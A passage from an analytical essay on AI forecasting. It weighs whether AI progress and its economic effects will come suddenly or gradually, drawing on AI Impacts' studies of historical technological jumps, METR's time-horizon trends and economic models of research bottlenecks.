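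### Whether copying can cause a jump

A large AI workforce need not appear suddenly. AI Impacts considered the argument that one human-level system could soon become a huge number of them, and concluded that it is confused. Nearly every product, and software most of all, takes much more effort to develop than to copy. A company that writes a better audio player can put it on millions of computers, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

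AI Impacts gives the same reply to a version of the argument based on training costs, which holds that whoever finds the right design will already own enough hardware to run vast numbers of copies. But that hardware could already run vast numbers of copies of the previous system, which was probably almost as good. Copying can therefore only amplify a jump in quality that has some other source. AI Impacts accepts that if human-level software had appeared at the time of its review, it might have spread quickly to a lot of hardware, but the jump would then have come from the software itself.

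This reply is less obviously right about the first system good enough to be worth using, because a company may have run no copies of earlier ones. Suppose a company has 5,000 researchers and an AI system that attempts jobs worth ten hours of a researcher's time. Failed attempts are worthless, and a researcher needs two hours to check each attempt. If 15% of attempts succeed, the average attempt yields an hour and a half of work and takes two hours to check, so the company has no reason to use the system. At 20% it breaks even, and at 21% it gains six minutes per attempt. The number of copies in use may jump from zero to thousands as the success rate passes 20%, but the benefit starts near zero and grows smoothly, so AI Impacts is so far right even about a threshold.

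The benefit can still jump if the success rate does. Developers release new models every few months, and one release might raise the rate from 15% to 40%. If all 5,000 researchers then spent an eight-hour day checking attempts, they would get through 20,000 and gain 80,000 hours' worth of work, twice what they could have done themselves in that time. More copies would add nothing, because nobody would have time to check their work.

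If AI can also do the checking reliably, however, the company could use as many copies as its chips can run, and its output might rise a hundredfold. AI Impacts could fairly answer that the improvement in checking caused the jump and copying only amplified it. But that improvement might be modest and still have an enormous effect if a million copies are available. The amplification therefore matters as much as the cause in judging how suddenly the world might change.

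The threshold is lower where results are already easy to check. If a computer can verify a proof, a system that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts is useful to anyone who can run 10,000 attempts. Mathematicians can therefore benefit from large numbers of copies long before a single copy is reliable, which makes the change more gradual.

### Limits to working in parallel

Even reliable copies can duplicate one another's work. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many robots, because it can do everything twice. But Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that making the same discovery twice is mostly worthless. More researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

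Standard models of economic growth allow for some duplication of research, but they imply that with enough researchers, progress could be arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. He imagines a project to double the productivity of a robot factory. However many of today's engineers join, they will not finish in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

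Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to work with AI, shows how severe this limit can be. If a share *s* of a project has to happen in sequence and *N* workers divide the rest perfectly, the project goes faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *N*)

If *s* is 5%, 100 copies finish about 17 times as fast as one copy, and 1.5 million copies finish only 20 times as fast. Real teams do worse because they also have to communicate. A team of 100 contains 4,950 pairs of members, and a team of 1,000 contains almost half a million.

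Amdahl's law limits how fast one project can go, but not how many projects can run at once. The 1.5 million copies could form 15,000 teams of 100, with each team working on a different problem about 17 times as fast as a single copy. So limits to parallel work are a stronger objection to a fast impact than to a large one, unless the important problems all depend on one another.

Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share their code and records, so switching from human to AI researchers might bring a large one-time gain. But this uniformity is also a weakness in today's systems. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed with each other. He thinks developers should eventually be able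 to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

The history of human research is only a rough guide to the value of extra researchers. EIG, an American economic policy group, notes that the number of researchers has grown a great deal in recent decades while productivity growth has been weak. Researchers may be duplicating one another's work, or the remaining problems may be harder. Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers. But losing nine tenths of its members may hurt a team far more than growing tenfold would help it.

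Trammell proposes a more direct test. Experimenters would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem and the same amount of time, and see at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate work. He says researchers have barely studied the question.

### A test on 4,452 economics papers

Many copies of an AI system can share the work of checking published papers, because each paper can be checked separately. Some economics journals require authors to publish a replication package with the data and code behind an article. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a language model to work through 4,452 of these packages from five leading journals. Many earlier large studies of reproducibility covered dozens or hundreds of articles.

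The workflow reran the calculations and flagged differences from the published findings in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%). In 963 of the 1,908 articles on which it ran a sensitivity test, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. In 496 articles, it also made a calculation more than ten times as fast without losing accuracy, either through better programming or through known mathematics that the original code did not use. In 923, it developed an extension that fitted the article's aims and assumptions.

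The project also shows that software is easier to update than a human team. When Schwartz and colleagues learn something from one article, they improve the workflow and apply it to the whole collection, whereas a professor with hundreds of research assistants would have to retrain them all.

The workflow does not aim to evaluate articles, and economists still have to decide which differences matter and which extensions are worth pursuing. A flagged difference might overturn an article's main result or might be a rounding error in an appendix, so the figure of 78% does not mean that most of the articles are wrong. *Scaling Reproducibility*, by Xu and Yang, describes a similar system that explicitly divides the work between researchers, who design fixed diagnostic tests, and software, which obtains the materials and runs the tests.

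Evidence from another field suggests that most such flags are sound. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used AI to compare machine-learning papers with their code. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of the flagged problems and judged 1.7% incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial. That system filtered out doubtful findings in a separate step, so other systems may do worse.

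AI has been less successful at writing new papers in large numbers. The APE project at the University of Zurich uses AI to produce complete evaluations of government policies. Two economists there had an AI verifier check 1,000 of these papers. It found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842, according to an article in *The Economist* that Cowen (2026) quotes in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*. A separate review of 100 papers accepted by leading journals found grave errors in one in ten, though the two results are not directly comparable.

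*Verifying the Verifiers*, by the same two economists (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026), argues that nobody can check thousands of papers by hand, so AI has to do that too. On its benchmark, the best models found about 30% of errors in early 2025, about 83% in February 2026 and 99% in July. Checking improved in stages, as AI Impacts would expect, but the share of missed errors fell from about 17% to 1% in five months. If checking becomes equally reliable outside the benchmark, human reviewers will no longer limit how many papers a team can produce. The quality of the ideas may then be the main limit. One comparison in *The Economist*'s article found that APE papers differ from published ones mostly in their ideas, not in their execution, and running more copies of the same model may not improve the ideas.

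## What the history of technology says about sudden jumps

Copying can amplify a jump in the quality of AI, but something else has to cause the jump. One way to estimate how likely such a jump is is to count how often other technologies have jumped. AI Impacts spent several years doing this and found that large jumps are uncommon, though not as rare as it first thought.

### Counting past jumps

The group collected 21 cases, such as ship sizes, explosives and penicillin, that looked likely to contain a sudden advance, and measured 38 related trends. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump equal to ten or more years of past progress, and 15 of those contained a jump equal to at least a hundred years.

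Many of these jumps were doubtful because the earlier data were too sparse or erratic to show a clear trend. AI Impacts therefore called a jump "robust" only if it was well outside any plausible continuation of past progress. Only ten events produced a robust jump equal to a century or more of progress at the earlier rate.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
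| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
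| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

Nuclear weapons are the most striking case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half to twice the power of TNT per unit of weight. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists several features that might explain the jump: physicists had only recently discovered fission, governments suddenly spent huge sums, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material.

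Several of the other events mattered much less. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its cargo holds. The Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city, and the German army used it mainly to frighten Parisians. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send a 98-word message.

Some celebrated inventions produced no clear jump. Penicillin did not put American deaths from syphilis even ten years ahead of their previous trend. The printing press changed the speed of progress more clearly than the level. The number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years after it.

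Jumps and sharp changes in the rate of progress often came together. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace made this observation quickly and says it needs checking, but if it is right, a jump in AI would be a warning of faster progress.

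### What the counts can hide

AI Impacts looked for cases that seemed discontinuous, so its figures are at best an upper limit for technology in general. The forecast also depends heavily on whether jumps are counted per year or per data point. The average trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, but 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. If developers release ten record-setting AI models a year, and each has a 1.4% chance of being a large jump, there is a 13% chance of at least one jump a year. That is probably much too high, because frequent releases divide progress into smaller steps. But 0.1% may be too low, because the average includes thousands of years in which very little changed.

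A forecaster on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, tried to get a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. The forecaster judged that 19 had plausibly made a sudden jump, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the possible jumps (24% of the sample) were big, including those in aviation, aluminium, radar and the transistor.

This sample is less biased, but the judgements are rougher because most came from reading encyclopedia entries. AI Impacts had already studied eight of the same technologies in detail and found jumps in only three. Such judgements can be uncertain. For example, AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* reports that the price data for aluminium seriously conflict, though people often say that a new smelting process made its price collapse in the 1880s. The type of transistor that later made modern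 chips possible was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and computing power per dollar kept growing at about the old rate when it appeared.

The forecaster guessed that about 10% of technologies have a large, robust jump at some point, and raised this to 30% for AI, but admitted having no principled method for the adjustment.

How often sudden jumps appear depends as much on what is measured as on which technology is studied. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in particular features of products, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 in other measures. An inventor can push one feature to an extreme at the expense of others, as the designers of the Paris Gun did. A jump in one ability of AI is therefore more likely than a jump in its overall usefulness.

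Measures that start from zero are a separate problem. When a company sells its first scooter, the number of its scooters rises from zero to one, which equals infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts leaves such cases out because otherwise every new product would count as a sudden jump. But this rule could exclude the event Bensinger predicts, if nothing before STEM-level AI can do a whole science by itself.

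AI Impacts replies that an important new ability would also cause a jump in some broader measure that already existed. For example, discoveries by AI alone may start from zero, but an important jump in them would also show up in the total number of discoveries. A high starting value on a new measure need not matter by itself. The first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide, but nobody considered its width important.

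Bensinger objects to using base rates here at all. In a 2021 online debate, he argued that people should estimate the impact of AI that reasons like a scientist from what scientific reasoning can do, not from the impact of the first steam engine or telescope. He said that someone who has walked into a bookshop should not worry that most shops don't sell books. Rohin Shah replied that he would start from a probability of a sudden jump of about 5% and raise it if AI depended on something as new as nuclear physics was in 1945, but he saw no sign that it did. They agree about the history but disagree about whether general intelligence is a new kind of thing.

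### Chess, Go and mathematics

Computers took decades to cross the range of human ability at chess. In 1967 the program Mac Hack beat a person in a tournament game, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. AI Impacts examined the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. Grace describes the trend as so smooth that a point just four years ahead of it is "eye-catching".

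AI also took decades to master Go, but the last stage was quick. A program first beat a complete beginner in 1968. In October 2015, AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional without a handicap. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, who was then ranked first. Bensinger relies on this last stage, quoting 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, on how AI went from losing to the weakest professionals to being unbeatable within about a year. He does call the example non-representative.

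Both descriptions of Go are accurate because they cover different parts of the range of human skill. The gap between a beginner and a professional is enormous, while the gap between a weak professional and a champion is small. The whole range is relevant to when AI will match ordinary scientists, and the top of the range is relevant to how long it will stay near the level of the best.

Yudkowsky thinks AlphaGo shows how easily trends can break, since it used few new ideas and still beat the trend in Go. Another participant in these debates attributed its jump above the trend to a jump in spending. If that is right, a similar break is less likely for AI in general, because companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it.

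Mathematics is a better guide to science than either game, and AI has crossed the human range there much faster. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 usually got the product of two two-digit numbers wrong. Six years later, VentureBeat reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This progress came through many successive models, but it took only a fifth as long as in chess.

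AI sometimes goes from poor to strong performance even faster. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models took six months to go from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of games at its basic difficulty.

### Recent trends in AI

Single games and subjects are narrow, so forecasters also follow broader measures. The best known comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish such tasks in minutes.

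The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, a doubling roughly every seven months. Growth has sped up since 2024, and by early 2026 the horizon was doubling in under four months, or growing about tenfold a year. Even with this acceleration, no single model has been far above the trend.

Recent horizons are harder to measure because few of the tasks are long enough to challenge the best models. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

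*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models were still improving exponentially at tasks that are easy to check, but did worse at work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are more than 30 times as long as those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own work.

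Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one score. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led at first with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. By late October, Epoch listed Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and just behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1 was an existing model and its score had still moved by two points, so gaps of that size mean little. Three companies had models at nearly the same level, as we would expect from continuous progress in a crowded field.

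The newest leading models are Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees. Progress on a related index that Anthropic uses for its own models has sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), though METR is unsure why. This too is a change in the rate of progress rather than a sudden jump.

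*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that all these measures can show which of two models is better but not by how much. A degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but a point on an AI index may represent a trivial improvement at one level and a major one at another. If so, nobody can tell whether a smooth line on a graph represents smooth progress in what AI can do.

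AI Impacts' thresholds also fit AI badly, because they are measured in years of progress. If time horizons double every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. An overnight jump from tasks that take a person one day to tasks that take a 40-year career would be a 10,000-fold increase, but it would put a new model only about four and a half years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate discontinuity, though it would surely be the most abrupt event in the history of AI. The low base rate of ten-year jumps is therefore little reassurance about a technology that improves this fast.

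### Whether valuable secrets remain

Sudden jumps may be rare because people rarely leave a large gain untouched until a single inventor can achieve all of it at once. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains that most technologies combine many small innovations and work to some extent even when some are missing. Early guns, for example, were worse than crossbows. The fifteenth-century arquebus was easier to use than a crossbow and did more damage, but it was slower to fire and less accurate. Muskets and then rifles followed, and each was worth making in its own right.

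The same essay describes two kinds of exception. Aircraft improved suddenly because very few people were working on them, and nuclear weapons did because a chain reaction cannot happen until every part is in place. AI has attracted far too much money to resemble early aviation. Anyone who expects a jump therefore has to argue that AI resembles nuclear weapons, or that most people working on AI are pursuing the wrong approaches.

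In a series of online conversations in 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about whether AI still has secrets, meaning important facts that hardly anyone has discovered. Christiano doubted that a small secret could transform such a large field. He said that useful inventions generally take a lot of work, and that larger rewards attract more people to do it. He also argued that the more people have searched a field, the less likely it is that they have missed an easy way to do much better. On his account, the Wright brothers could get ahead because the first aeroplanes were nearly worthless and few other people bothered to work on them.

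Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but he thought this might mean 20 or 200 people rather than $100 billion. He also denied that a forerunner with most of the ideas must have a fair share of the impact. He asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and now has a tenth of Amazon's value.

A reader of the debate also objected that a field can look crowded or empty depending on how it is defined. Few people were building aeroplanes in 1903, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. After any breakthrough, a defender of Christiano's view could say that the successful approach had been a separate field with few people in it.

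Christiano answered that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in a large field people notice it and invest heavily before it takes the lead. Observers would then see two smooth performance curves approaching each other and could predict when they would cross. He still put the probability of change as abrupt as Yudkowsky expects at 10% to 20%.

Events since then fit Christiano's view better. The biggest recent change in method came in 2024, when developers began to train language models to reason step by step. Rival companies copied it within months, and METR's trend grew steeper but did not break. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that a secret can't affect any trend before somebody discovers it.

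They disagree much less about what happens later. Bensinger says that Christiano, too, expects little time between human-level science and superintelligence. Christiano himself told an interviewer that by the time AI reaches human level, progress "has probably exploded and is occurring very quickly". The history of jumps therefore matters mainly for how much warning people will have before AI reaches human level.

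### Sudden effects of smooth progress

Even if AI improves smoothly, its effects may come suddenly, as happened with the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, as fast as the best ocean liners, but it could not fly far. Aeroplanes gained speed and range year by year, while ships still held the record for the fastest crossing. When an aeroplane could finally cover the distance in 1919, it went about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The record therefore jumped in a single day, after sixteen years of steady improvement in aeroplanes.

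Intercontinental missiles had an even sharper threshold. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its journey, so it must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, and the first one to cross was bound to be far faster than any aeroplane. Grace notes that anyone who followed the progress of rockets could have predicted this jump, even though it was sudden.

Yudkowsky expects AI to cross thresholds of this kind. He points out that the first nuclear reactor was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became fully so in 1942, and that this gradual approach did not make the change less abrupt. He gives AlphaFold as a smaller example, because it became accurate enough to start replacing laboratory methods only with its second version.

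AI Impacts doubts that such thresholds often matter to the wider world. Its gun example implies that people who foresee a valuable threshold will spend heavily to reach it, until the cost cancels most of the gain. This argument holds only if people can see the threshold and pay to cross it sooner. In 1910, no amount of money could have bought an aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic. The public may also be shocked even if investors are not. One reader of the Alignment Forum survey asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous to the Aztecs.

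The threshold that matters most for STEM-level AI is the level of human scientists, because a system slightly below it might be worth little and one slightly above it might replace them all. AI Impacts argues that there is no single level to cross, because people vary a great deal in skill and machines overtake them at different times on different tasks. It would reconsider if the human range were very narrow on some important dimension. Evidence from chess and Go suggests that the range is wide, but AI is now crossing it in years or months instead of decades, which leaves much less time between the first scientist it can replace and the last.

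## Economic models of research with steps that AI cannot speed up

Suppose a biology project takes 100 weeks. The researchers spend 70 of them reading, planning, analysing data and writing, and 30 waiting for cells to grow. If AI makes all the desk work instantaneous, the project still takes 30 weeks, so it runs only 3.3 times as fast. AI that does the desk work ten times as fast cuts the project to 37 weeks, which is most of the possible saving.

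Amdahl's law applies here too, with slow experiments in place of steps that have to happen in sequence. But once the desk work takes no time, cutting the laboratory time shortens the whole project by the same proportion. If the researchers could halve the wait to 15 weeks, the project would run 6.7 times as fast as it did originally.

The calculation assumes that the project needs the same experiments however good the thinking is. But better thinking might make some experiments unnecessary, and economists have a standard way to describe how far one can substitute for the other.

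### How easily thinking can replace experiments

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input to production can replace another. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because extra left shoes are useless without right ones. For research that combines thinking (*T*) and experiments (*E*), the usual formula for output (*R*) is:

*R* = [*a* × *T*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − *a*) × *E*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

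Here σ is the elasticity and *a* is the weight of thinking, which is 0.7 in the example. Set *T*, *E* and *R* to 1 today, and let thinking grow while experiments stay the same. If σ is below 1, the power on *T* is negative, so the term for thinking shrinks towards zero as thinking becomes more plentiful. Output then approaches a ceiling of:

(1 ÷ (1 − *a*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times as much thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
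|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.75 | 11 | 37 |
| 0.9 | 19 | About 51,000 |
| 1 | 25 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 53 | No ceiling |

An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same ceiling as the 100-week project. The ceiling rises steeply at higher elasticities and disappears at 1, where the formula becomes *T*^0.7 × *E*^0.3. Whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 0.9 therefore makes an enormous difference to what unlimited thinking could achieve, but a much smaller difference to what 100 times as much thinking could.

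### People and machines in research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies this reasoning to a laboratory with a fixed budget. He divides research into many tasks that people or machines can do. Machines include telescopes and centrifuges as well as AI, and the laboratory uses one for a task only if it does more per dollar than a person would.

Machines can advance by getting better at the tasks they already do or by taking over more tasks. Getting better at existing tasks has a small effect. Wages make up about two thirds of research spending, and equipment, buildings and materials make up the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, machines that were infinitely good at every task people don't do now would make progress only 2.25 times as fast. If AI can do only half of those tasks, because the others need things like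 microscopes and electricity, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

The ceiling formula above would give 1.5 instead of 2.25. Benjamin Jones's figure is higher because the laboratory in his model can spend the money it saves on whatever is still scarce. This can make the impact larger without making it faster. A laboratory that spends 70% of its budget on desk work could use the savings to run more experiments side by side and get up to 11 times as much research for its money, but each project would still take 30 weeks.

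Taking over more tasks has a much larger effect. If AI is infinitely good at everything it does, the model gives these ceilings:

| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times today's |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 75% | 36 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Benjamin Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. To do that, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the tasks that humans do. If it took over 80% of them, machines about ten times as productive as today's would be enough to reach that speed.

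In the table, raising the automated share from 50% to 75% multiplies the ceiling by four, and going from 75% to 90% multiplies the ceiling by more than six. Steady automation would therefore produce accelerating progress, with the largest gains at the end. A sudden jump would require AI to take over many tasks at once, which is roughly what Bensinger expects of a general reasoner.

The results depend heavily on the elasticity, and the evidence for a value of 0.5 is indirect. Benjamin Jones relies on his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found an elasticity below 1 in every one of the hundreds of scientific and technical fields it covered, with a median of about 0.5. But that study measured how well a strong team member makes up for a weak one, and did not test how well reasoning can replace an experiment.

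He also points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. This is good evidence that an enormous improvement in one task can have little effect on a whole field, but weaker evidence about the effect of AI that does most of the field's tasks.

A different model shows how much the choice of formula matters. In their chapter *AI in Science* (not the survey of the same title by Codreanu and colleagues), Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into four stages: finding questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. They multiply the productivities of the four stages. A poor stage therefore lowers overall productivity but doesn't limit how far it can rise, because a hundredfold improvement in one stage makes the whole process a hundred times as productive if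 the others stay the same.

The slides for *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) include an example from chip design that better fits a ceiling on how much AI can speed up research. In that example, AI has cut circuit layout from months to hours, but choosing what to build, manufacturing it and testing it still limit how fast the whole process can go.

### Weak links

Economists call a task that limits everything else a weak link. The standard illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although millions of other parts worked. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford (not Benjamin Jones), uses computers as his main example. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his observation that people now have about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers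 of the early 1970s on their desks, but are not 100 million times as productive.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the whole American economy around weak links. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, partly because most estimates of the elasticity between machines and workers fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower. They also note that computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share would have risen.

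Software accounts for about 2% of the economy, so making it infinitely productive would raise total output by less than 1%. Doing the same for all mental work that can be done from a computer, estimated at a third of the economy, would raise output by just under a fifth. These figures hold everything else constant, including the rate of invention.

The model's forecasts do let AI speed up invention, which in turn speeds up automation. Jones and Tonetti ran it under two assumptions about how fast machines improve:

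- If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business since 1950, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with steady growth.
- If all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches nearly 10% a year by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Infinite income is a sign that the equations no longer describe reality, but the result shows how much the outcome depends on the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year in both cases.

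The historical half of the paper supports Benjamin Jones's finding that automating more tasks matters most. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the growth in American business productivity since 1950 would have disappeared if machines had improved as they did but had taken over no new tasks. To get this figure, they asked ChatGPT how many tasks industries had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. The figures depend too much on ChatGPT's answers to settle how fast AI will change the economy.

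Critics mostly dispute the models' inputs rather than their logic. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) puts growth in the fastest scenario of the paper it criticizes at 13% a year by 2040. It predicts at least 30% instead, because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Charles Jones assumes. Research tasks that looked safe from automation have recently been automated quickly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) writes that computers can invert matrices very quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Language models now routinely suggest hypotheses, though people still make most of the final choices.

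Weak links also give Bensinger's first argument some of the support that his footnote lacked. Benjamin Jones describes a "double bottleneck" in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. Suppose two equally important fields combine with an elasticity of 0.5. If one becomes ten times as productive, their combined output rises by 82%. If both do, it rises by 900%, far more than twice 82%. Automating all the sciences at once could therefore be worth much more than the sum of the gains from automating each one separately, even if no insights passed between fields.

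### Amodei's limits to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, accepts that bottlenecks exist but expects much faster progress. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asks how much each further gain in intelligence would help, and lists five things that limit it:

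- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better reasoner could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **People.** Laws, habits and the ethics of human trials restrict what anybody can do.
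- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and every computation needs some energy.

He forecasts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in the field. He thinks talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them repeatedly and many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial sequences behind CRISPR, but took about 25 years to turn them into a tool for editing genes.

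Both observations have other explanations. Successful scientists attract money, equipment and good students, which help them succeed again, and a discovery often looks obvious only afterwards. Still, CRISPR is a real case in which what researchers needed already existed in nature, and progress depended on somebody seeing its use.

Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a century of biology in a single year, because some experiments have to follow others. He is more open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, since many projects could run at the same time. He argues that clinical trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so doctors need huge studies to detect a benefit. The messenger RNA vaccines for COVID-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

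Amodei's forecast can be reconciled with Benjamin Jones's model. A century of progress in ten years is a tenfold acceleration, which is possible in the model if AI takes over somewhat more than half of the human tasks in biology. Amodei assumes that AI will do nearly all of them, either by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people which experiments to run. Neither the forecast nor the model establishes how much of a biologist's work AI can do without physically handling anything.

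Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. One contributor to the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* could not see how anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks he describes cannot be bypassed. But a study of whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years takes ten years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result.

### Why adoption may take decades

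A discovery also has to reach people before it changes their lives. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this stage will be slow even if AI research becomes arbitrarily fast. Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors brought little measurable gain in productivity, because factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings around production lines and hire, train and organise workers differently.

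Safety slows adoption further. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because every round of learning on real roads risks killing someone. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition.

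Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument from adoption to discovery. Much of an organisation's knowledge is in its employees' heads, so AI cannot learn it by reading. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy requires experiments on people, and they think societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers expand those experiments quickly.

This is a strong reason to doubt that the whole economy will change within a year or two of a breakthrough, but it applies less well to science. Biologists began using AlphaFold's predictions without rebuilding their laboratories, and Amodei notes that once a drug exists, doctors and patients usually use it. The delay may also be shorter than it was for electricity in fields where the product is software or a proof.

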